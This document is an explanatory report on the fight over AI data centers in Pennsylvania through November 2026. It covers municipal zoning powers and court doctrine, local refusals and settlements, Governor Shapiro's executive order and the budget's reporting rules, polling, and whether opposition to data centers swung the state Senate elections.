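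All of these surveys describe a hypothetical project whose terms respondents can take for granted, but residents facing a real proposal have to decide whether to believe the company. In Global Strategy Group's survey, the share of people who distrusted AI companies to look out for them on data centers was 27 points higher than the share who trusted them. For local elected officials, the share who trusted them was 11 points higher than the share who didn't.

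## What a Pennsylvania community can do about a proposed data center

A local council may have to approve a data center even if 68% of voters oppose it. Duquesne Law's *PA Moves to Restrict Data Centers* explains that Pennsylvania's townships and boroughs have only the powers over land that the legislature expressly grants them. Those powers come from the 1968 Municipalities Planning Code and don't include banning a lawful land use because it is unpopular.

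Springdale, a borough near Pittsburgh, approved a data center in December 2025. The borough manager said approval was "mandatory and not discretionary" because the application complied with the borough's ordinances, TribLive reported.

### The path of a proposal

A zoning ordinance divides a municipality into districts and lists the uses it allows in each. If data centers are a permitted use in a district, the developer needs no special vote to build one there. If they are a conditional use, the council or board of supervisors must hold a public hearing and decide whether the project meets the conditions in the ordinance. If they are a special exception, the zoning hearing board makes a similar decision. If the district doesn't allow data centers, the developer can ask for a rezoning.

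A developer may be able to use more than one of these routes. In Archbald, a borough near Scranton, Provident Realty Advisors applied in October 2025 under rules that required no special vote. The next month the borough created a zone where data centers were a conditional use, and Provident applied again under the new rules. DeSmog's *Pennsylvania Town Votes Buzzer-Beater ‘No’ on Data Center Mega-Project* (2026) raises the possibility of Provident returning to its first application.

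A conditional use hearing works more like a trial than a public meeting. The developer calls witnesses and has to prove that the plan meets the conditions, and residents with party status can present evidence against it. Saying that most of the town is opposed does not help much. Tamara Misewicz-Healey, who helped form the group Stop Archbald Data Centers, gave the council a list of what she said a developer had failed to provide, including a letter on electric capacity and a sound study. WVIA's *Archbald denies 18-building data center campus during special Friday afternoon meeting* (2026) also explains that a project wins automatic approval if 45 days pass without the hearing continuing and the two sides have not agreed to an extension.

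The developer also needs land development approval for its detailed plans. The municipality must judge those plans by the rules in force on the day the developer filed, even if it had already advertised stricter rules, according to National Law Review's *Commonwealth Court Restricts the Pending Ordinance Doctrine*. In the case it describes, a township enacted a new ordinance in 2020, after the developer had applied. The law firm Babst Calland notes that the court did not apply the ordinance to that plan.

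Hazle Township refused land development approval for 15 buildings at Project Hazelnut, the campus where Governor Shapiro had signed his fast-track permitting order a year earlier. Around the start of June 2026, a county judge rejected the developer's appeal, which delayed the project but did not end it. According to the Monroe County Planning Commission's *Data Center Planning Guide* (2026), the judge reasoned that the developer should have gone to the zoning hearing board because the township's ordinance has a special exception process for uses it doesn't mention.

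State environmental permits cover matters such as air pollution from generators. Municipalities can ask for copies of the applications, but the Monroe County planners warn them not to duplicate or contradict the state's review. Since August 2026, the governor's order has required developers to get local approval before they receive state permits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In a major shift, Gov. Josh Shapiro restricts data center development* (2026).

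Either side can then appeal a local decision to the county's Court of Common Pleas. Residents who organize late may have little left to challenge. In June 2026 a Chester County judge rejected two appeals against a data center in East Whiteland Township, calling one "frivolous," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). People had protested an expansion of the project that March, but the appeals concerned a 2018 zoning decision and a 2024 plan approval.

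### Why a municipality cannot ban data centers

The Municipalities Planning Code requires zoning to accommodate reasonable growth, including nonresidential development. Pennsylvania courts have long held that a municipality may regulate a lawful use but must leave a realistic place for it within its borders.

The Monroe County Planning Commission traces this rule through a series of state Supreme Court decisions, mostly about housing. In *Appeal of Girsh* (1970), the court ruled that a township could not leave apartments out of its zoning altogether. The township in *Surrick* (1977) allowed them only in a business district covering about 1.14% of its land, much of it already built up, and the court held that this was less than a fair share. Under *Fernley* (1985), once a challenger shows that an ordinance bans a lawful use completely, the municipality must justify the ban on grounds of public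 health, safety, morals or welfare.

None of the leading cases in the guide concerns a data center. An older one about quarries, *Exton Quarries* (1967), gives towns some room to argue because the court cautioned that not every municipality must provide for every conceivable use. But few townships seem eager to test that argument. North Penn Now reports that Montgomery Township, outside Philadelphia, concluded on its solicitor's advice that its zoning could be illegal because it did not provide for data centers.

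The rule applies to the municipality as a whole, not to each piece of land, so a township that sets aside a realistic area for data centers can keep them out of its other districts. Under the Code, neighboring municipalities that plan together can provide for a use somewhere in their shared area instead of in every town. That could suit a small borough with no good site, if a neighbor is willing to host the data centers.

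A developer that owns or has an interest in land can challenge an ordinance under Section 609.1 of the Code by arguing that the ordinance is invalid and submitting an amendment to fix it. An ordinance can be vulnerable even if it mentions the developer's proposed use. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2024) describes a company that challenged a township's billboard rules this way. The township allowed billboards in two kinds of district, but the company argued that the setback and location rules left nowhere to put one.

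If the developer wins the challenge, the court can set aside the municipality's decision, and the project may go ahead without any local standards written for data centers. The Pennsylvania Municipal League's *Data Centers and Gas-Fired Power Plants* says that developers have used such challenges, or the threat of them, to intimidate municipalities across the state.

In Clifton Township, Lackawanna County, a developer argued that the zoning excluded data centers. The supervisors settled unanimously on 2 January 2026, after 24 people spoke against the agreement. They got a smaller campus but had to accept buildings taller than their zoning allowed, according to WVIA's *Clifton Twp. Supervisors settle with data center developer, residents promise litigation* (2026). Opponents then challenged the settlement in court.

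A municipality can also correct its zoning ordinance before a developer challenges it. The law firm Houston Harbaugh explains that under Section 609.2 of the Code, a municipality can declare its own zoning invalid and get 180 days to write new rules, during which landowners cannot bring competing challenges. Montgomery Township did this in March 2026.

A municipality can use this procedure only once every three years, and using it does not affect projects already filed. East Whiteland started the procedure in spring 2026 after residents objected to a plan to enlarge a data center's footprint by 60%. MONTCO Today's *East Whiteland Revising Data Center Zoning Ordinance Following Opposition* (2026) reports that the new rules will not apply to that plan.

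### Whether a municipality can impose a moratorium

Pennsylvania municipalities cannot stop accepting applications while they rewrite their rules. Hellam Township, in York County, tried this in 1995 with a temporary halt on certain kinds of development, and landowners sued. In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), the state Supreme Court held that the Municipalities Planning Code does not give municipalities the power to impose such a halt.

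The court was interpreting a statute, so the legislature could grant the power by amending it. On 24 June 2026 the state House passed House Bill 2496, which would let a municipality pause data center applications for up to six months. The vote was 201 to 1, according to MeriTalk SLG. The pause would date back to when the municipality notified the public of the meeting agenda, and the new rules would cover any application filed during the pause. The sponsor, Paul Friel, said towns need a way to prevent a "race to file," according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Pa. House passes Friel bill to create ‘pause button’*.

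Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Skip Over Data Center Moratorium Proposals and Tax Breaks* reports that Senate Bill 1345 would have allowed 18-month pauses. But by 22 October, with the session almost over, the Senate had not passed the House bill. The only data center regulation to reach the governor in 2026 was a requirement to disclose energy and water use, so *Naylor* still applied.

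Data centers could override local zoning if they obtained public utility status, according to *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026). The House passed a bill to prevent this in the last week of its session, but the Senate did not.

### Writing an ordinance in advance

A township that adopts zoning rules before a developer applies can decide where data centers may go, how far they must be from homes, and how much noise they may make. Designating a place for them also weakens the argument that the township's zoning excludes them. The environmental group PennFuture, which publishes a model ordinance, argues in *Putting Data Center Development in its Place* that it is too late to create restrictions once a proposal arrives.

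Such an ordinance can fail if it is too strict. In June 2026, Manchester Township limited data centers to its industrial districts and added other rules that make one unlikely to be built there, according to The Keystone's *Manchester Township passes ordinance to restrict data centers*. Residents may want that outcome, but a developer bringing a *Surrick* challenge would have to prove something close to it.

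An ordinance can also provoke opposition. In Tobyhanna Township, a group of residents challenged a zoning change connected with a data center proposal, arguing that it benefited a single landowner. Zoning for data centers is politically difficult because the council has to choose a place for them when most voters don't want one nearby.

It also matters who drafts the rules. The stated purpose of a model ordinance on the state business chamber's website is to permit data centers under "reasonable, performance-based standards" (PA Chamber, 2026). A township that wants tighter control might prefer to start from PennFuture's model ordinance.

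### Attaching conditions and negotiating payments

Springdale's council approved a data center with 19 conditions. The borough's outside counsel had judged that the developers would very probably win an appeal if the council refused, so the borough could have paid legal costs and still ended up with a data center on terms it had not chosen.

One condition of the borough's approval requires the developer to sign a community benefits agreement, a binding contract that often includes local investments. In February 2026 the borough was using a consultant and a $100,000 grant to prepare for negotiations (Engel, 2026). It had already approved the project, so it could no longer threaten to reject it, but the developer still needed an agreement to satisfy the condition.

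A benefits agreement can also go further than an ordinance. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* says the city's data centers may not exceed the existing noise level at nearby homes and parks, with testing before and after they open. In a quiet neighborhood, this is stricter than a fixed decibel limit. But somebody has to measure the noise and enforce the contract for as long as the data center runs, and the agreement doesn't help people who object to data centers altogether.

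Supporters argue that communities should take the money while they can negotiate. The sums can be large enough to transform a small town, according to the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA (2026). WHP 580's *Middlesex Township Approves Major Data Center Project* (2026) reports that the township approved part of a 16-building complex 2–0 in September 2026, with a $14 million benefits agreement. Some landowners also want the projects. The Keystone interviewed a farmer in Conewago Township who thought a data center was perfect for his land.

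*2 PA Towns Show How to Move Forward with Data Center Projects* (2026), published by the gas industry outlet Marcellus Drilling News, acknowledged concerns about noise, lights and water but argued that reasonable people could resolve them. One of its two examples was Olyphant, a borough next to Scranton's suburbs, where the dispute was far from over.

That spring, Olyphant declared its zoning invalid because it excluded data centers. This procedure is meant to give a borough time to plan, but a firm linked to the businessman Charles DeNaples sued, asking the court to overturn the declaration and honor an earlier vote on a data center amendment.

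On 17 November 2026 the council voted 5 to 2 to settle with another company, ERCOR Triboro LLC, and accept $101 million in community benefits. Bolus (2026) reports in *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* that the agreement left out the Mid Valley School District. The school board met the next day to press for students and staff to be protected from the nearby data center campus.

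Three days after the vote, Judge Terrence Nealon asked the parties to clarify the settlement and wanted the school district to attend a hearing (Bolus, 2026, *Lackawanna County judge seeks clarification in settlement agreement*), so the payment was not yet secure. A settlement spares a borough the risk of losing in court, but neighbors and other public bodies may have to live with terms they did not negotiate.

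Money also seems to change few minds. Spotlight PA found that even multimillion-dollar donations did not appear to be moving public opinion.

### Refusing a project

Refusal is the only choice that gives opponents what they asked for, at least until a court rules. Several Pennsylvania municipalities chose it in the year to November 2026:

| Place and project | Local decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
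| Hazle Township, Project Hazelnut | Refused land development approval by December 2025 | Judge rejected the developer's appeal and pointed it to the zoning hearing board |
| Montour County, Talen Energy | Refused to rezone, February 2026 | No known appeal by July |
| Archbald, Project Scott | Refused 5–0, 27 March 2026 | Developer appealed |
| East Vincent Township, Pennhurst | Refused unanimously, 21 May 2026 | Developer planned to appeal |
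| Upper Merion Township, King of Prussia | Refused unanimously, 12 August 2026 | Developer could appeal |
| Archbald, Wildcat Ridge | Refused unanimously, 21 October 2026 | Developer could appeal |

Most of these refusals are too recent to tell how many will survive in court. The rejected plans include large projects, such as 1.9 million square feet of data center at Pennhurst, a former state hospital (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and nearly 5 million square feet on five properties in King of Prussia (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The King of Prussia data center complex is rejected*, 2026).

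Archbald refused two projects in very different circumstances. DeSmog's *Data Centers Are Poised to Engulf a Pennsylvania Town* (2026) reports that developers wanted to put up 51 data center buildings in the borough, which has about 7,500 people. Helbing, a Penn State law professor from Archbald, says the proposed sites cover 14% of its area.

Project Scott would have put 18 buildings on more than 400 acres beside a borough park. The council held the first hearing on 11 February 2026 and planned to continue on 23 March, but the local newspaper failed to print the legal notice for the second hearing. The developer would not agree to extend the 45-day deadline, which fell on Saturday 28 March. The day before, the council voted 5 to 0 to refuse the permit, and more than 200 residents stood and cheered.

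The borough's solicitor wrote that the council had not decided on the merits and had voted "strictly to avoid a deemed approval." The vote kept the borough from missing its deadline but left the council with an incomplete record to defend. The developer claimed that it had won automatic approval on 31 March anyway, according to Audacy's *Developer claims "deemed approval" for Archbald data center*, and it appealed. The Valley View School District joined the legal fight.

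The developer made public pressure part of its case. Nine days before the vote, the council replaced its president and vice president amid anger over data centers. The developer's lawyer called the change legal but said it suggested "institutional manipulation for a predetermined outcome." Council members who promise voters they will reject a project may make the rejection harder to defend.

The council took longer over Wildcat Ridge, a plan for 14 buildings on 578 acres. It declined to recuse itself and heard the final testimony on 9 September (Bolus, 2026, *Archbald borough council decides against recusal, listens to final testimony*). It had 45 days to decide and refused the project after 42. Bolus (2026), in *Archbald council unanimously denies zoning for hyperscale data center campus in borough*, describes the decision as a hurdle for the campus rather than the end of it. Because it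 had completed the hearings, the borough should be better able to defend this refusal than the one in March.

Montour County came closest to stopping a project outright. Talen Energy, which had sold Amazon a data center site beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant, wanted the county to rezone 870 acres around another power station. Public attendance at the local planning commission's meetings rose from five people to more than 300, according to Development Docket (2026), and the commission voted against the request. County commissioners rejected it in February 2026. The Monroe County planners looked for an appeal by Talen and found none.

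Talen asked the county to change its zoning, while the developers in Archbald and Springdale argued that they met the existing rules. Opponents are in a stronger position when a project needs a rezoning, because the county can refuse it. Talen could still have argued that the county's zoning excluded data centers, but by April officials had drafted an amendment to provide for them.

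## Whether the opposition changed votes and state policy

In July 2026, 74% of registered voters in Pennsylvania opposed an AI data center in their community, but only 42% said AI data centers were important to their choice for governor. Data centers still became a major subject of state policy that summer, and three Democrats who unseated Republican senators in November said the issue had helped them win.

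### How much the issue weighed in the governor's race

Quinnipiac University read voters a list of 11 issues and asked which, if any, were important to their vote for governor. Data centers came tenth, ahead of only climate change (40%). The economy (74%), the cost of living (73%) and healthcare (66%) led the list. Voters could choose as many issues as they liked and chose about six on average, so someone who called data centers important may have cared more about five other issues.

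Of the voters polled, 74% opposed a local data center and 42% named the issue as important to their vote. Because these figures add up to 116%, at least 16% of voters must have done both, and at most 42% could have. That leaves at least 32% of voters, more than two in five opponents, who opposed a local data center without naming the issue as important to their vote. About 22% of voters were opposed and also following data center news very closely, which gives another rough idea of how many felt strongly.

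A month later, Altoona Mirror's *Shapiro order puts curbs on data center growth* (2026) called data centers the state's "hottest political issue." That is compatible with their tenth-place ranking, because reporters cover township meetings that draw hundreds of people, while a statewide poll also counts people who live far from a proposed site. Some of the 51% who named energy costs may also have had data centers in mind.

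### Why voters approved of Shapiro but not of his handling of data centers

In the same July poll, 24% of voters approved of how Governor Josh Shapiro was handling data centers, while 56% approved of his work as governor. Disapproval was 34% on both questions, so nearly all of the gap in approval comes from voters without an opinion, who were 42% of voters on data centers and 11% on his job overall.

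Many of those who did disapprove were choosing a candidate based on other issues. Among Democrats, 24% disapproved of his handling of data centers and 96% planned to vote for him, so at least 20% did both. Those Democrats alone made up about 7% of all voters.

Shapiro did worse among voters who followed the subject very closely, with 53% disapproving of his handling of it and 29% approving. But this group was only a quarter of voters, so those in it who disapproved were about 14% of all voters. Some were surely Republicans who would have opposed him anyway.

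Voters who wanted to punish Shapiro for his early support of the industry could vote for his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, who called for a temporary pause on all data center development. Shapiro never imposed one. However, 58% of voters in July and 44% of likely voters in October hadn't heard enough about Garrity to have an opinion of her, so many probably didn't know her position on data centers.

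Shapiro led by 59% to 34% among likely voters in the October Quinnipiac University Poll, and 63% approved of his work. In the same poll, 64% expected data centers to do the state more harm than good, so at least 23% must have held that view and still backed him. His lead had been 13 points in July, but that lead was among registered voters, so the two polls can't show whether his August executive order won him support.

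### What lawmakers passed with the budget

Shapiro announced his data center standards, the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements, in February and released the details on 27 May. The legislature was working on its own bills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Democratic-led House voted 104 to 95 on 24 March to make data centers pay any extra costs their electricity demand causes.

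*Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that that bill, House Bill 1834, would have barred utilities from passing data center costs on to other customers. It would also have required data centers to get about a third of their energy from clean sources, including nuclear power, and to pay a fee if they pulled out of a contract with a utility.

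The bill stalled in the Republican-led Senate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here’s what’s in — and not in — Pennsylvania’s $50.8 billion state budget* (2026), by July both chambers had also passed language repealing the sales tax exemption for data center equipment, and each had advanced its own bill to let municipalities pause development. None of this became law. Both chambers must pass identical text, so members of both parties could vote for restrictions that never took effect.

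Lawmakers enacted new data center rules only in the Fiscal Code, a long bill that accompanies the budget. It passed the House 188 to 14 and the Senate 46 to 4, and Shapiro signed it on 12 July as Act 21 of 2026, according to LegiScan's *PA SB146* (2026). Data centers with a peak demand above 10 megawatts must send the Department of Environmental Protection a yearly report, starting on 1 July 2027. That threshold covers most of the planned projects. A single building at Amazon's Salem Township campus would use nearly five times the threshold.

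Each report must give the data center's monthly energy, natural gas and water use for the previous year, along with its energy and water sources. It must also name the parent company and estimate the next year's demand. The reports will be public, and an operator that fails to file one faces a fine of $10,000 a day.

Another provision lets the state's Public Utility Commission check the demand forecasts that utilities send to PJM. One utility had forecast growth of more than 200% over nine years, while the next highest forecast was 11%, Utility Dive reports. A forecast that counts a project twice, or includes one that will never be built, can lead PJM to buy too much capacity and raise everyone's bills.

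Neither provision limits how much power or water a data center may use. Sierra Club's *State Budget Analysis* (2026) called the reporting rule "not meaningful or comprehensive" oversight, and Tom Schuster, who directs the group's Pennsylvania chapter, told Huangpu that "half-measures and reporting requirements" were no substitute for real policy. This criticism is fair if the aim is to protect residents directly. But residents and officials have had to rely on developers' estimates or figures from other states when arguing about water and power, and the reports should give them measurements from Pennsylvania.

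Others feared that lawmakers would go too far. Rob Bair, head of the state's council of building trades unions, supported House Bill 1834 and Shapiro's standards but warned that a moratorium could needlessly hold back growth. The PA Chamber, the state's main business lobby, said that ending the tax exemption would discourage investment. According to its *2026-27 State Budget Rundown* (2026), it also persuaded the Senate to add an exemption to the bill allowing local pauses, for projects with power purchase agreements (contracts to buy electricity). That could have let some of the most advanced projects go ahead during a pause.

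House Majority Leader Matt Bradford, a Democrat, said his Republican counterpart in the Senate, Joe Pittman, had "no interest" in regulating data centers. Pittman replied that Bradford had misrepresented him and that Republicans were open to letting municipalities decide on moratoriums.

### What Shapiro's August order requires

On 18 August, Shapiro signed Executive Order 2026-05, which put much of his plan into effect without the legislature. Fourteen months earlier he had been "all in on AI," but he now called the companies "recklessly" pushing data centers "greedy" and "predatory," according to The Express' *Gov. Shapiro signs data center executive order. Critics say it falls short* (2026).

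The order mostly concerns projects with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. It directs the Department of Environmental Protection to draw up a consent agreement, a binding document in which a developer accepts the GRID requirements on energy costs, openness with the community, jobs and the environment. A developer's choice to sign or not determines how the department treats its permit applications:

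| | Developer signs the agreement | Developer does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| When the state starts its review | As applications arrive | After the project has all its local approvals and any water permissions it needs |
| When the state issues permits | One by one, once the project has all its local approvals | Only after the state has reviewed every application for the project |
| GRID requirements in the permits | Yes, as far as the law allows | Not under the order |
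| State guarantees on processing times | Start once the project has its local approvals | Do not apply |

The Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) announced that the order directed agencies to make all data center proposals seeking state permits comply with the requirements. The order's text is less strict, since a developer can refuse to sign and still get permits later. Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) notes that the order is not a moratorium, though it makes it much harder to build a data center without following the standards. Delay is expensive for a company that wants its computers running as soon as possible, so most large developers may well sign, though a patient one could wait.

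The review rules also apply only to applications that developers submitted after 18 August. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office states in the order that the department had by then received applications related to 20 proposed data centers. The new rules would cover those projects only for permits they had not yet applied for.

Other parts of the order apply more widely. It removes every data center from Shapiro's fast-track permitting program and bars state agencies from using nondisclosure agreements for data center projects. It also directs the Department of Revenue to require new applicants for the sales tax exemption to comply with the GRID requirements. Lawmakers had declined in July to attach those conditions, and the order takes effect only "to the extent permitted by applicable law," so a developer that lost the exemption might challenge it in court.

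Shapiro has less control over electricity bills because the Public Utility Commission makes the decisions. The order instructs his special counsel for energy to lobby the commission for rules that would make utilities cut power to data centers before other customers in a shortage, unless a data center has secured enough new capacity to meet its whole demand. The special counsel must also argue that other customers should not pay for the extra power supply PJM plans to buy for data centers.

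The most useful change for residents may be the requirement for local approval, which gives a council's refusal more force. Municipalities still can't ban data centers, and the order creates no rights that residents could enforce in court.

Environmental groups were divided over Governor Shapiro's executive order on data centers. Vote Solar's *PA Executive Order Signals Progress on Data Center Accountability* (2026) welcomed it, while critics told reporters that it fell short. Among lawyers for the industry, Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) warned that the order "could materially reshape" how companies develop and run data centers in the state.

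Shapiro said that residents had changed his mind. NBC News, as quoted by the Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026), reported that he repeatedly credited conversations with concerned Pennsylvanians. A governor seeking reelection has an obvious reason to say so, but the timing is consistent with his account. Opposition had risen for months, more voters disapproved than approved of his handling of the issue, and the election was 11 weeks away. His statements and the timing are better evidence that the opposition affected policy than anything in the election results.

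### What happened on 3 November

Shapiro beat Garrity in a landslide. Democrats also took control of the state Senate, which Republicans had led since 1994. They defeated four Republican incumbents and lost one seat, turning a 27–23 Republican majority into a 26–24 Democratic one, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Shapiro gains powerful trifecta as Democrats win both House and Senate* (2026). In the House, Democrats had won at least 111 of the 203 seats by the next day, with four races undecided.

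Brian Wrightson, a Democrat who had worked in IT for 40 years, unseated Republican state Senator Rosemary Brown of Monroe County, in northeastern Pennsylvania. He told the Altoona Mirror (*Data center disgust played big role in state Senate flip*, 2026) that data centers were the biggest issue in his part of the state. Mark Pinsley and Eileen Hartnett Albillar, who also beat sitting Republicans, said data centers were among the top issues in their districts.

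### Whether anger over data centers won the Senate seats

Data centers could have changed control of the Senate only by deciding at least two of the four seats. If Democrats had won only three, the chamber would have been tied at 25–25, and the Democratic lieutenant governor could have broken the tie on who runs it.

The evidence that opposition to data centers changed votes comes mainly from what the winners said. Their statements are weak evidence because candidates hear most from people angry enough to come to a meeting, and winners benefit from claiming that voters endorsed their positions. Altoona Mirror's *AI data centers took beating in midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns nationwide spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. This spending shows only that campaigns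 expected the issue to change votes.

A national Democratic wave is a strong alternative explanation for the election results. Democrats won control of Congress, flipped at least five governorships, including Texas and Ohio, and gained full control of six more state governments. In Pennsylvania, likely voters in October wanted Democrats to control the US House by 54% to 39%, and 60% disapproved of President Trump. Data centers were not among the top issues for most voters nationally.

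Democrats were already targeting Brown in December 2025, before Quinnipiac's February poll, along with three other Republican senators, Frank Farry, Tracy Pennycuick and Jarrett Coleman, according to the Altoona Mirror (2025). The pollster Chris Borick told the paper that favorable district lines and a difficult year for Republicans had put a Democratic majority within reach. The Keystone reported that Shapiro had carried four of the Republican-held districts up for election by 4 to 9 points. Democrats would have won all four if everyone who voted for him there had also voted for the Democratic candidate for state Senate, and a wave election can reduce ticket-splitting without any new issue.

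Shapiro's victory also counts against the idea that voters were punishing the industry's supporters. He had courted developers early on, yet he easily beat an opponent who wanted to pause their projects. Voters may have forgiven him because he changed course, but it is at least as likely that party and his general popularity mattered more.

Opposition to data centers could still decide the race in a close district. If 110,000 people vote and the winner leads by two points, the margin is 2,200 votes, and 1,100 people switching sides would erase it. That is one voter in a hundred, so the issue could affect who wins even if it ranked tenth in a statewide poll.

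Comparing places would be a better test than asking the winners. These senators' districts last voted in 2022, so an analyst could measure how much the Democratic margin had grown in precincts near proposed data centers and in similar precincts elsewhere:

extra swing = growth in margin near proposals − growth in margin in similar places

If the Democratic margin grew by 14 points near proposed sites and by 10 points elsewhere, the general swing toward Democrats would explain about 10 points, leaving 4 for data centers and any other local causes. If that extra swing was the same across a whole district, it could have decided a race the Democrat won by three points, but not one won by six. This comparison would miss anger that was just as strong far from any site, which is plausible because higher electricity prices reach customers across the grid. Asking voters in surveys why they voted as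 they did could help detect such anger, especially if the question came before any list of issues.

Coleman had sponsored the Senate bill to allow local moratoriums of up to 18 months, while Pennycuick had championed data centers. If voters were reacting to those records, the swing against Pennycuick should have been larger than the swing against Coleman. Two districts differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but a larger swing against Coleman would weaken the claim that the data center issue won the seats.

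Pennycuick's suburban and rural district northwest of Philadelphia had two proposed data centers in Limerick Township, one of them 2.8 million square feet. Voters may have had trouble telling the candidates apart on the issue. WHYY's *How data centers could impact the control of the Pa. legislature* (2026) reports that both sides in the fight for the legislature ran advertisements claiming to oppose data centers and portraying their opponents as supporters. Because an issue has less effect on who wins when both candidates take the popular side, the opposition may have changed politicians' promises more than election results.

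The evidence so far shows that the wave was large enough to explain the result without data centers, but it doesn't rule out that data centers made a difference in Brown's district or elsewhere. The wave and the issue are also hard to separate completely, because Democrats across the country tied data centers to electricity prices and made the cost of living central to their campaign.

### What the new legislature plans for 2027

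Democrats will control both chambers and the governorship from January. *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (Rizzo, 2026) reported on 13 November that Democrats who flipped seats intended to make data center regulation a priority. The party's leaders gave it less prominence. The day after the election, Shapiro listed the minimum wage, mass transit, housing, reproductive rights and child abuse survivors' ability to sue, but not data centers.

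Legislators will most likely start with the measures that failed in 2026. Bills expire at the end of each two-year session, so supporters will have to reintroduce House Bill 1834 and the proposal for local pauses and pass them through the House again. The Senate's incoming Democratic leaders have no reason to hold them up as Republicans did. A law would also be harder to undo than the August order, which Shapiro or a later governor can rescind at any time.

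Democrats disagree about how far to go. Shapiro wants to keep the sales tax exemption for developers that meet his standards, while some of the party's lawmakers want to end it. Wrightson would prefer never to see a data center in Pennsylvania. The building trades unions, usually allies of the party, want the construction work and oppose a moratorium. A bill needs 26 votes to pass the Senate, the number of seats Democrats will hold, so one Democratic defector could block any bill that no Republican supports.
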